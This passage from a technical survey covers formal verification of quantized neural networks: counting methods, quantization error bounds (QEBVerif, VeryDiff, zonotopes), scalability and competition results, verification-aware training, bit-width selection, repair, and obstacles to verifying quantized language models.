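Baluta and colleagues chose counting over sampling for this reason. The SAT solver searches for violating inputs directly, and they found that NPAQ's running time hardly depended on how common those inputs were. Counting can also help when condition A is so restrictive that permitted inputs are hard to generate at random.

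This advantage matters only if it is important to know exactly how rare violations are, for example in a device that processes billions of inputs a day. About three million samples without a failure are enough to show that fewer than one input in a million violates a property, and an ordinary verifier is enough to show that no input does. Sampling is often the only option for compressed networks too large to encode, and a later section covers the certificates it can provide.

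### Which inputs are likely?

All these shares depend on an assumption about how likely each input is. NPAQ and BDD4BNN give every permitted input the same weight. In the example, 3.5% of the inputs violate the property, but a device's failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how often it receives those inputs.

Weighting all inputs equally can be misleading, even for small changes to a real image. Among all versions of a 100-pixel image with up to four flipped pixels, 96% have exactly four, so the share that is adversarial mostly reflects what happens when four random pixels flip. Dust on a lens or a shift in lighting affects neighbouring pixels together, and the failure rate under such changes could be very different.

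Baluta and colleagues suggest giving inputs different weights as future work, but someone would still have to choose the weights. Sampling from recorded inputs avoids specifying a distribution, but the estimate applies only if future inputs resemble the recorded ones.

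## How far can quantization move a network's output?

The methods so far analyze a quantized network on its own. Another approach compares it with the network it came from and asks how far apart their outputs can be. A quantization error bound is a proved limit on this distance over a set of inputs. If f is the real-valued network and f̂ its quantized version, a bound of ε means that

|f̂ⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x)| < ε

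for every input x in the set and every output j.

Such a bound can extend a proof about the original network to the quantized one. Suppose a verifier has shown that one class's output exceeds every other by at least 0.9 throughout a region, and that ε = 0.4 is a valid error bound there. Quantization can lower that output by at most 0.4 and raise any other by at most 0.4, so the lead is still at least 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the predicted class stays the same. With ε = 0.5, the lower bound on the lead is −0.1, so the test is inconclusive. The quantized network may still be robust, because the two errors may never both reach 0.5 in these directions on the same input.

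A robustness proof for the original network carries over to the quantized network if the lead is more than 2ε throughout the region. This is useful because verifiers for real-valued networks handle larger networks, and one real-valued proof can serve several bit widths, each with its own error bound. However, the real-valued proof must show more than ordinary robustness, which only requires a positive lead. The same reasoning works for other properties that hold with some slack. If the original network's output never exceeds 39.5 and ε is 0.4, the quantized network's output never exceeds 39.9.

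The factor of two can make the test stricter than necessary. If quantization raises every output by 0.5, no lead changes, but ε has to be more than 0.5, so the test requires a lead of more than 1. One could avoid this by adding a layer to both networks that subtracts each rival's output from the winner's, and bounding how far these leads can move.

### Why subtracting two intervals is not enough

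The simplest way to bound the quantization error is to compute an output interval for the original network and another for the quantized network, then subtract one from the other. Suppose the two networks are identical and their output lies between 0 and 1. The difference is always zero, but subtracting the intervals gives a range from −1 to 1, because it allows each network to receive a different input.

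The same thing happens with a single weight. The example neuron from the first section stores the weight 0.70 as 45/64, or 0.703125. For an input x between 0 and 1, the original product lies between 0 and 0.70, and the quantized product lies between 0 and about 0.703. Subtracting the first interval from the second gives a range of −0.70 to 0.703. But both networks receive the same x, so the true difference is 0.003125x, which is at most 0.003125.

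Paulsen and colleagues built ReluDiff on this idea in 2020. It compares two networks with the same layer structure by computing, layer by layer, an interval for the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons. If the final interval is too wide, it splits the input region and analyzes each part separately. Their second tool, NeuroDiff, uses tighter approximations. Both tools can compare a network with a version whose weights are quantized, but they don't model the rounding and clipping of activations. According to *QEBVerif*, an earlier method by Li, Drummond and Duncan covered quantized activations, but only for networks with one input, one output and ten neurons per hidden layer.

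### Tracking the difference through one layer

The tool QEBVerif extends this approach to networks with quantized weights and activations. Let w and x be a weight and an input in the original network, and w̃ and x̃ the values that represent them in the quantized one. The difference between the two products is

w̃x̃ − wx = w̃(x̃ − x) + (w̃ − w)x.

The first term carries forward the difference from the previous layer, and the second comes from rounding the weight. The tool sums these terms over all inputs, adds the difference between the biases, and allows half a step in each direction for rounding the result.

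The paper works through a small network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The inputs are integers, the first from 6 to 12 and the second from 3 to 9. The original network divides them by 15 and the quantized one by 16, so the two networks already differ slightly before the first layer. The first hidden neuron has weights of 1.2 and −0.2, which become 1.25 and −0.25. Its activations have steps of 1/4, so rounding adds up to 1/8 in either direction:

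| Source of the difference | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| First input | −0.063 | −0.031 |
| Second input | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| First weight | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Second weight | −0.030 | −0.010 |
| Rounding the result | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| Total | −0.194 | 0.133 |

The next step is the activation function, which is a ReLU in the original network and clips values at both ends in the quantized one. If neither function changes its neuron's value, the difference stays the same. If the original neuron always outputs 0, the difference equals the quantized neuron's output. If the quantized neuron is always at its upper limit t, the difference is t minus the original output. There are 18 combinations of cases for the two neurons, compared with nine for two ReLUs, because the quantized neuron can also reach its upper limit.

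For the second hidden neuron, the difference before activation lies between −0.204 and 0.123. The original neuron outputs at most 0.2 and the quantized one at least 0, so the lower bound on the difference rises to −0.2 after activation.

The output layer follows the same rule as the first step, except that QEBVerif leaves the final outputs unrounded. If a device rounds them too, the bound grows by another half a quantization step, and any clipping of the outputs needs separate treatment.

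A second version of the analysis replaces intervals with linear expressions in the network's inputs, so that more of the shared terms cancel. These are the results for the small network, along with the actual differences on all 49 possible inputs:

| Method | Range of the output difference |
|---|---|
| Subtracting separate intervals | −0.264 to 0.330 |
| Tracking differences as intervals | −0.245 to 0.118 |
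| Tracking differences as linear expressions | −0.197 to 0.205 |
| Running both networks on every input | −0.152 to 0.002 |

The version with linear expressions gives a tighter lower bound here but a looser upper bound. Both ranges are valid, so combining the tighter bounds gives −0.197 to 0.118. Even then, the largest possible difference appears to be 0.197 instead of 0.152.

### An exact second stage

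If this analysis cannot prove the bound, QEBVerif writes a mixed-integer program that contains both networks, using single-network encodings like those described earlier. A solution to the program gives an input on which the outputs differ by at least ε, so if there is no solution, the bound holds. Absolute values aren't linear, so for a difference d, QEBVerif introduces η = max(d, 0) and uses |d| = 2η − d. For example, if d is −0.5, then η is 0 and 2η − d is 0.5.

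This stage makes the method complete in principle, but it depends on Gurobi, so the concerns about solver tolerances from the integer-programming section also apply. The tool's own calculations use 32-bit floating point, so a rounding error could also affect a bound that only just holds.

The researchers tested the first stage on five MNIST classifiers with between 894 and 4,890 neurons, including inputs and outputs. For each one they used 30 images with an attack radius of 3 and five error bounds, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which makes 150 tasks. The table shows how many bounds each method proved, where "tracking" means the version with linear expressions:

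| Hidden layers | 4 bits, subtraction | 4 bits, tracking | 8 bits, subtraction | 8 bits, tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 | 61 | 88 | 64 | 136 |
| Two of 100 | 0 | 49 | 0 | 108 |
| Three of 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 86 |
| Two of 512 | 2 | 35 | 1 | 128 |
| Four of 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 27 |

Some of the remaining bounds may be false, in which case no method could have proved all 150. Tracking took about one to three seconds per task on the two smallest networks and around five minutes on the largest.

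Depth reduces the number of bounds proved more than width does. At 8 bits, tracking proved more bounds for two layers of 512 neurons than for three layers of 100, although the wider network has almost seven times as many parameters. Each additional layer multiplies the uncertainty from the previous one.

Plain difference intervals sometimes prove more bounds than linear expressions do. On the 8-bit network with one hidden layer, they proved 126 bounds at radius 6, compared with 105 for linear expressions, and 102 at radius 10, compared with 71. These results contradict the paper's general statement that linear expressions still perform best at larger radii.

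On ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, even simple subtraction sometimes did better. For one of these networks at radius 3, with five inputs and error bounds between 0.05 and 0.4, the numbers of proofs out of 25 were:

| Method | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracking with linear expressions | 0 | 10 | 24 | 25 |

*QEBVerif* explains that rounding errors at 4 bits are large and grow from layer to layer in the linear expressions. Direct interval analysis avoids this because it accounts for the limited range of the quantized values. Coarse rounding may also turn many small activations into zero, which would leave narrow intervals to subtract.

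The researchers ran the full method on 2,700 tasks, with a limit of one hour each and up to 24 processor threads. The first stage alone proved 60.2% of the bounds. With the mixed-integer program, which can also show that a bound is false, the tool settled 85.7% of the tasks. Adding the difference intervals for hidden neurons as constraints raised this to 88.6%, or 79 more tasks. To save time, the researchers left out the network with 4,890 neurons, so the largest network they tested with the full method has 1,818.

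In these experiments, QEBVerif bounds only the change in the predicted class's output. That isn't enough to extend a robustness proof from the original network to the quantized one, because another class's output could still rise by any amount. For an MNIST classifier, the proof would require bounds on all ten outputs. The paper's general definition covers every output, but the reported success rates do not measure how often the tool could prove that stronger property.

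Analyzing two networks at once takes a lot of computation, so parallel computing is an obvious next step. Huang and colleagues, who developed EQV, have applied parallel computing to δ-equivalence, where δ is the permitted difference between the two networks' outputs.

### Keeping track of shared uncertainty

Unlike an interval, a zonotope records where a value came from. It writes each value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1. For example, an input x between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5e. The product 0.70x is then 0.35 + 0.35e, and 0.703125x is about 0.3516 + 0.3516e. Because both contain the same e, subtracting the first from the second gives roughly 0.0016 + 0.0016e, which has the correct range of 0 to about 0.003. Activation functions aren't linear, so they have to be approximated, and each approximation adds a new noise symbol to cover its error.

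*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses this representation in a tool called VeryDiff. The tool computes one zonotope for each network's values and a third for the difference between them, updating all three at every layer. Two ReLUs can be in nine combinations of states, and the tool represents the difference without additional error in six of them. If the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and tries again.

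VeryDiff proved more bounds than NeuroDiff on both benchmarks they share, 169 compared with 121 on ACAS Xu and 457 compared with 410 on MNIST. On tasks that both solved, VeryDiff's median speedup was 43 times on ACAS Xu and 4.5 times on MNIST. In another set of MNIST tests, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many bounds with the third zonotope as without it. However, the second network in each pair was a pruned version of the first, with some weights or neurons removed, and both used real arithmetic. The results therefore show that tracking differences helps, but VeryDiff does not model the rounding of activations.

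In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) treat rounding and clipping as a single operation and enclose its steps between two parallel lines. For example, if a neuron's rescaled sum s lies between −2 and 3.2 and its output is 0, 1, 2 or 3, their rule places the output within 5/6 of the line 2s/3 + 1/2. Treating them together takes one new noise symbol, whereas handling rounding and clipping separately would take two. They prove that no other pair of parallel lines around the steps can be closer together.

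The lines still allow impossible outputs, such as −5/3 when s is −2. A more precise version of the method therefore adds constraints, which here keep the output between 0 and 3, and finds the final bounds with linear programming. Debbas and colleagues also tried up to four constraints per neuron instead of two, but the bounds were less than 1% tighter and took up to almost twice as long to compute.

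They compared the method with the first stage of QEBVerif on ten ACAS Xu networks, using one input point and 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the error intervals and the average running time:

| Attack radius | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, linear expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 in 0.09 s | 8.5 in 0.42 s |
| 6 | 4.7 in 0.17 s | 14.9 in 0.49 s |
| 13 | 111.9 in 0.41 s | 74.0 in 0.61 s |
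| 19 | 326.5 in 0.54 s | 194.4 in 0.64 s |
| 26 | 705.6 in 0.69 s | 435.0 in 0.66 s |

At the two smallest radii, the new method reduced the average width by 84% and 68%. Most of this reduction came from the lower precisions. At radius 6, the average width fell from 34.3 to 5.1 with 6 bits but rose from 2.8 to 3.7 with 10 bits. From radius 13 onwards, QEBVerif's intervals were narrower overall. Zonotopes without the added constraints took only about two milliseconds per task, but their intervals were more than 50% wider than those computed with the constraints.

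Debbas and colleagues analyze the two networks separately, with separate noise symbols, and then subtract the results. Their method therefore shares a weakness with interval subtraction, which probably explains why it does badly at large radii. At radius 19, its bounds change by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, so almost all of their width must come from the size of the input region rather than from quantization. Using the same noise symbols for both networks' inputs made almost no difference to the average. The activation functions still added separate symbols for each network, and these may account for most of the width.

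Even the narrow intervals are of limited use. An average width of 1.4 requires an ε of at least 0.7 on average, which is larger than any bound in QEBVerif's ACAS Xu tests. The comparison also leaves out QEBVerif's mixed-integer program, which can prove tighter bounds but takes much longer.

### Bounds that exceed the lead

At low bit widths, an error bound may be far too large for the transfer argument to work. For the largest MNIST network in the QEBVerif experiments, the average error interval at 4 bits and radius 3 was 50.3 wide. The corresponding ε is at least 25, so the winning class would need a lead of more than 50. Yet the 4-bit network classified 97.71% of test images correctly, compared with 97.97% for the original. This small loss suggests that much of the interval's width comes from approximation, although test accuracy can't rule out large errors on other inputs. At 8 bits the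 average width fell to 6.2, which still requires a lead of more than 6.

A classifier's confidence gives a sense of what these leads mean. The softmax function turns outputs into confidences by raising e to the power of each output and dividing by the total. If one class has a confidence of at least δ, all its rivals together have at most 1 − δ, so no rival can have more than that. It follows that the class leads every rival by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)):

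| Confidence | Lead of at least | Error bound must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| 99.99999% | 16.1 | 8.06 |

An error bound of 1, the tightest in the MNIST tests of QEBVerif, is therefore enough to preserve the prediction wherever the original network is at least 90% confident, provided the bound covers every output. The loosest bound, 8, requires a lead of 16, and an MNIST network with that lead is more than 99.999% confident. The number of bounds a tool can prove is thus a poor guide to how often a robustness proof will carry over to the quantized network. Smaller errors make a proof more likely to carry over, and a later section covers methods that choose bit widths to meet a required bound.

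### Small differences that change decisions

Two networks can have nearly the same outputs and still predict different classes. If the original outputs are 0.51 and 0.49, moving each by 0.015 toward the other gives 0.495 and 0.505, which changes the predicted class. At the boundary between two classes, their outputs are equal, so no positive error bound is small enough to guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

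Top-1 equivalence requires both networks to predict the same class for every input in a region. Teuber and colleagues found pairs of networks that met an error bound but were not Top-1 equivalent. They expected that tracking differences would at least speed up proofs of Top-1 equivalence, but it made the proofs slower. They attribute this to the requirement that the quantized or pruned network keep the original's top class in the lead, however small the original lead is. If the error interval allows that lead to shrink at all, it can't rule out a change of class.

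They therefore propose the weaker requirement that the networks agree wherever the original's confidence is at least δ. (This δ is a confidence threshold, unlike the one in δ-equivalence.) The original network's top class then has a guaranteed lead over the others, and the error bound only needs to show that the second network doesn't reverse it. This allows verification of much larger input regions than the neighbourhood of one image. The regions can also contain a boundary between classes, because the original network's confidence is low near the boundary and the requirement doesn't apply to those inputs.

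Teuber and colleagues tested this on classifiers for particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where networks must respond so quickly that pruning is highly desirable. VeryDiff proved 77 instances, while the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the instances both solved, VeryDiff had a median speedup of more than 300 times. α,β-CROWN could give guarantees for only ten networks. For three of these, neither tool could prove agreement below a confidence of 99.99999%, so their guarantees cover very few inputs.

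These results are also for pruned networks, but the argument that derives the lead from confidence depends only on the original network's outputs, so it would work equally well with a quantization error bound. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs on which the original network is unsure, and those may be the ones where a changed decision matters most. If the original network is confidently wrong about an image, the proof only guarantees that the quantized network will make the same mistake.

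## How large a network can be verified, and what helps?

Exact tools have solved robustness problems for multi-bit networks with up to about 2,000 neurons, many of which are input pixels. The table gives results on MNIST classifiers. "Solved" means the tool proved robustness or found a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues obtained the figures for Henzinger and colleagues' bit-vector tool by running it on the same network as QVIP.

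| Tool | Year | Neurons | Bits | Attack radius | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT encoding, Narodytska and colleagues | 2017 | 1,294 | 1 | 1 / 5 | 5 min | 90% / 96% |
| Bit-vectors, Giacobbe and colleagues | 2020 | 890 | 6 to 10 | 1 or 2 | 16 h | At least 81% |
| Bit-vectors, Henzinger and colleagues | 2020 | 894 | 6 | 1 / 4 | 2 h | 84% / 0% |
| QVIP | 2022 | 894 | 6 | 1 / 4 | 2 h | 100% / 81% |
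| EQV | 2023 | 1,818 | 8 | 4 / 8 | 30 min | 89% / 18% |

The largest bit-precise result is from Jia and Rinard, who verified one-bit networks with about 48,000 neurons in a fraction of a second per image. It doesn't fit these columns because they report verified accuracy, which also depends on how many images the network classifies correctly.

### Why the rows are hard to compare

The total neuron count can be a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The networks with 894 neurons have 784 inputs and 10 outputs, which leaves only 100 hidden neurons. The largest EQV network has 1,024 hidden neurons, about ten times as many, but only twice as many neurons in total. A convolutional network has many neurons but few connections per neuron, which may be why Giacobbe and colleagues could verify one with 2,238 neurons at 6 bits.

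The attack radius also affects some networks less than others. The one-bit network in the first row starts by converting each pixel to black or white, so changing a pixel's brightness by one step usually has no effect.

The same tool can give very different results on networks of the same size. Henzinger and colleagues solved 55.7% of the instances at radius 4 on their 6-bit network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tool on a 6-bit network with the same layer sizes and solved none. However, on a network with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, they solved 54.6%, and their results at the other radii were also within about a percentage point of those Henzinger and colleagues reported. Training, hardware and time limits could explain the differences, but the close match suggests that the two papers may describe the same network differently.

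### What makes an instance slow

The number of undecided neurons usually affects how hard a network is to verify more than the total number of neurons does. A neuron is undecided if some permitted inputs take it past a clipping limit and others do not, and each undecided neuron can double the number of cases to check.

The example neuron from the first section shows how the attack radius affects this. With a bias of −0.60, its accumulator holds −1427 and its output is 0. Its weights are 45 and −29, so increasing the attack radius by 1 can raise the accumulator by at most 74. Up to a radius of 20, the output is always 0, and the verifier can replace the neuron with a constant. At 21, the accumulator can reach 127, which rounds to an output of 1.

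Small input changes can have a much larger effect on neurons that read a whole image. If a neuron has 784 inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of 10, changing every input by one step can move the sum by 7,840, or about 61 output steps after division by 128. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks have only five inputs, which helps explain why ESBMC could prove a property of all 45 of them.

Increasing the radius slows verification only up to a point, because counterexamples become easier to find once the radius is well above the largest safe one. Zhang and colleagues report that QVIP can handle radii of up to 30, but the radius alone does not show how difficult its instances were.

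Depth can matter as much as width, as it did for QEBVerif's error bounds. At radius 8, EQV left about half of the images undecided on a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. It also left about half undecided on a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, which has 2.7 times as many parameters.

The effect of the bit width depends on the encoding: added bits slowed the bit-vector tools steadily, but not QVIP.

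Extra time helps only a little. When Huang and colleagues raised EQV's limit from 5 to 30 minutes, the number of undecided images on the largest network fell from 15 to 11 at radius 4 and from 87 to 82 at radius 8, but did not change at radii 12 and 16. They also found a larger share of undecided images for quantized networks than for the original ones. This suggests that quantized networks are harder to verify, though the difference may also reflect the more mature tools for real-valued networks. Three years later, Debbas and colleagues still describe exact methods for quantized networks as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

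### The scale of real-valued verification

The best place to compare real-valued verifiers is VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organizers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 instances. The largest network is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest network tested with EQV. VGGNet16 was also the largest network a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

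This comparison exaggerates the lead of real-valued verification. The VGGNet16 benchmark has only 18 instances, and some of them allow just one pixel to change. Other large networks, such as the competition's image generators, have very few inputs. The generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small pieces and analyze each one. Two tools solved 20 of the 21 generator instances.

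Residual networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, illustrate the difference better. They have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs. With 100 seconds per instance, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 127 of 200 instances and found counterexamples for another 33. The benchmark already excluded images that a simple method could verify. EQV's largest network has about 670,000 parameters, and EQV solved only 18% of the instances on it at radius 8.

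A high share of solved instances can include few proofs. Another VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks with seven hidden layers of 250 neurons. The MNIST version has 575,000 parameters, close in size to EQV's largest network. The best tools solved 152 of the benchmark's 180 instances with about 30 seconds for each, but 127 were counterexamples and only 25 were proofs.

The best tools use GPUs to combine bound propagation with branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose, they split the problem and bound each part separately. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much the splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample with gradients, then tries bound propagation without splitting. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. In a benchmark of 60 difficult instances, each tool found 11 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also proved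 27 instances and SuperSimple proved none.

### Quantized networks in the competition

Ladner and colleagues describe only three quantized networks, all binarized traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters that were already part of the 2025 competition. The benchmark checks three images per network at radii from 1 to 15, with a limit of eight minutes per instance. None of the published benchmark descriptions mentions a network with multi-bit integer arithmetic.

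The competition also does not require proofs to be bit-precise. The organizers check a counterexample by running the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes neural networks in floating-point arithmetic. They have no such check for proofs, and many of the verifiers assume real arithmetic. If a counterexample meets the output condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but the counterexample does not refute another tool's proof, so two tools can receive full points for opposite answers.

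The difference between real and floating-point arithmetic may not matter for one of the traffic-sign networks. It has only binary parameters, while the other two also contain real-valued batch normalization constants. If the pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, every sum in this network is a whole number small enough for float32 to represent exactly. A proof over the real numbers would then also hold for the running network, as long as the verifier handles a sum of exactly zero the same way the network does.

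Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. The organizers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code. However, a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark therefore turns 3SAT formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, much like the hardness proof described earlier. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goals include proofs that others can check.

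### Training a network to be verifiable

Changing how a network is trained can help more than improving the verifier. For one-bit networks, Jia and Rinard achieved larger speedups by changing the training than by building a faster solver. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to multi-bit networks in *Quantization-Aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*.

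Ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve the output for each training image. Their method also computes an interval that bounds each neuron's value for all images within the attack radius, and trains the network on the worst combination of outputs that these intervals allow. Suppose the correct class has an output of 2.6 and the only other class has 1.2. The softmax function then gives the correct class a confidence of 80%. If the intervals run from 2.0 to 3.0 for the correct class and from 0.5 to 2.5 for the other, the worst combination is 2.0 for the correct class and 2.5 for the other, and the confidence falls to 38%. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of this confidence, rises from 0.22 to 0.97.

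Training on this loss raises the lower end of the correct class's interval and lowers the upper end of the rival class's interval. Once the intervals no longer overlap, bound propagation alone proves robustness for that image.

The intervals must account for the network's rounding, or they would describe a different network. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two values, so applying them to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval. Training again treats the slope of rounding as 1 to obtain useful gradients. This approximation affects only how well the training works, because a proof comes from computing the bounds for the finished network, which requires no gradients.

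Lechner and colleagues also developed a complete verifier that runs entirely on a GPU. When the bounds are too loose, such a verifier can split the set of inputs. For example, suppose two neurons both copy the same input, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −3 to 3. Splitting the inputs into {0, 1} and {2, 3} gives a range from −1 to 1 for each half, which is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A quantized network has finitely many inputs, so repeated splitting eventually reaches single inputs, which the verifier can check by running the network.

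This approach suits a GPU, which can compute bounds for thousands of parts at once using the same matrix operations that run the network. An ILP solver's search is harder to parallelize; EQV, for example, gained only a little from extra threads. Splitting still takes exponential time in the worst case. It works best on networks trained to have narrow intervals, and Lechner and colleagues report that combining such training with splitting outperformed earlier methods for training and certifying robust quantized networks.

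### The cost in accuracy

Narrow intervals usually require small weights, because each layer multiplies the width of its input intervals by the magnitudes of its weights. Small weights also make it harder for the network to respond to genuine differences between images. Ladner and colleagues report how large this trade-off is for recent real-valued networks that researchers trained with bounds on CIFAR-10. They used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

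| Attack radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Networks trained only for accuracy routinely exceed 90% on this dataset. Robustness therefore reduces accuracy by several percentage points at the smaller radius and by more than 30 at the larger one.

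The two networks at the smaller radius also show how the verifier can limit what training achieves. The wide network has lower verified accuracy and more than twice as many timeouts. If every image that timed out were robust, its verified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network could therefore be more robust, but the available proofs do not show it.

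The loss is larger for one-bit networks. At the smaller radius, Jia and Rinard's best verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was less than half that of the standard-width network in the table. Quantization is not responsible for the whole difference, because the real-valued networks benefit from several more years of research on training. One-bit networks are also extreme, and an 8-bit network should lose much less. Still, anyone choosing a network because it is easy to verify should compare its ordinary accuracy with that of the network it would replace.

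### Choosing bit widths with a verifier

One can look for a quantization that preserves a property, instead of retraining the network. Layers can use different numbers of bits, and using fewer in any layer saves memory. But robustness is non-monotonic in the number of bits, so one cannot assume that adding bits always makes a network safer.

*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) alternates between a search program and a verifier. The search program looks for the smallest bit widths at which the quantized network classifies a list of examples the same way as the original. The verifier then looks for an input in the chosen regions that the two networks classify differently. If it finds one, *CEG4N* adds it to the list and searches again.

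The small classifier from the second section shows how this works. Suppose the permitted inputs are 1, 3/2 and 2, and the device supports two or three fractional bits:

| Input | Original | Two fractional bits | Three fractional bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 3/2 | A | B | A |
| 2 | B | B | B |

If the list starts with the inputs 1 and 2, the search chooses two fractional bits. The verifier then finds that the two networks disagree at 3/2. With this input on the list, three fractional bits is the only supported choice that works, and the verifier confirms that the networks agree on all three inputs. One fractional bit would also have worked, so on a device that supported it, a search that only added bits could have missed the solution with the fewest bits.

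Each counterexample rules out at least the current choice of bit widths, so the loop must end if every verification run does. The final proof guarantees that both networks predict the same class throughout the chosen regions, but accuracy elsewhere has to be tested. The proof is bit-precise only if the program being verified rounds values, including activations, the same way the device does.

*Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Quadapter, a tool that works layer by layer. For each layer, it computes a preimage, the set of incoming values for which the rest of the network satisfies the property. It then chooses the preceding layer's bit width so that all of that layer's possible outputs stay within the set.

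Suppose the last layer receives two values, h₁ and h₂, and the property is 2h₁ > h₂. The exact preimage can have a complicated shape in a larger network, so the tool uses a simpler set that lies entirely inside it. Here one such set requires h₁ to be at least 0.5 and h₂ to be at most 0.9. The preceding layer multiplies an input between 0.8 and 1 by 0.70 to get h₁ and by 0.80 to get h₂. These are the results of rounding the two weights:

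| Fractional bits | Weights | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Inside the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.80 to 1.00 | No |
| 2 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.75 | Yes |

Two fractional bits are therefore enough for this layer. With one bit, 2h₁ always equals h₂, so the property actually fails. In other cases, the tool may reject a bit width that would have worked, because the simpler set leaves out part of the preimage.

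Quadapter uses mixed-integer programming to find these simpler sets, so its guarantees depend on both the solver's arithmetic and the encoding. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used it to preserve robustness and the absence of backdoors. Each proof covers only the specified property and input region. The example rounds only the weights. If the device also rounds h₁ and h₂, the ranges must include that rounding error for the result to apply to the device.

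### Repairing a network after quantization

*QNNRepair* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tries to repair a quantized network that already makes mistakes. It takes the original network, the quantized version, and a set of test inputs, some of which the quantized network gets right and some wrong. It compares the two networks to find the neurons most likely responsible for the errors, then uses linear programming to look for changes to those neurons' weights that correct the failed tests without making the passed ones fail.

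The method can handle image classifiers such as MobileNetV2, ResNet and VGGNet, which are far larger than the multi-bit networks in the table at the start of this section. This is possible because its constraints describe individual test inputs rather than every image in a neighbourhood, and for a fixed input, a neuron's sum is a linear function of its weights.

A solution to the linear program guarantees at most that the adjusted neurons behave as required on the inputs used for the repair, and even this needs another check if the new weights have to be rounded again. Song, Sun and colleagues found that repair improved accuracy in most of their experiments, including on separate validation images, but these test results don't prove robustness. A tiny change to an image used for the repair could still make the network fail, and a robustness proof from before the repair no longer applies because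 the weights have changed.

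## What stands in the way of verifying a quantized language model?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feedforward network much like the classifiers in earlier sections, but also attention and normalization.

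Attention lets tokens exchange information. The layer multiplies each token's list by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant one token is to another, it multiplies one token's query by the other's key, component by component, and adds up the products. The softmax function turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values. A layer has many units that do this, called heads. Normalization keeps the numbers at a similar size, usually by dividing each token's list by its root mean square.

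To generate text, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

### Most quantized models still compute in floating point

The most common way to compress a language model is to round only its weights. GPTQ rounds them in sequence and adjusts the rest to compensate for the error so far. AWQ first scales up the weights that multiply the largest activations, so they lose less precision. Both usually store 4-bit integers, with one scale for each group of, say, 128 weights.

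When the model runs, the processor converts these integers back to floating point. A stored 11 with a zero point of 8 and a scale of 0.02 becomes 0.06, which the processor multiplies by a 16-bit floating-point activation. The model is therefore still a floating-point network, but its weights come from a small set of values. The methods for integer networks don't apply to it, and its sums still depend on the order of the additions.

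The stored weights of a quantized model don't determine its arithmetic. Depending on the processor, the program llama.cpp may convert the weights in its GGUF files to floating point, or round the activations to 8 bits and multiply integers within each block of weights. These methods compute different functions from the same file. Quantizing a model twice can also produce different files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that honest runs of one version of a quantizer gave three different files, depending on the software build, and that the published file matched none of them. A bit-precise proof therefore has to refer to a specific file and program.

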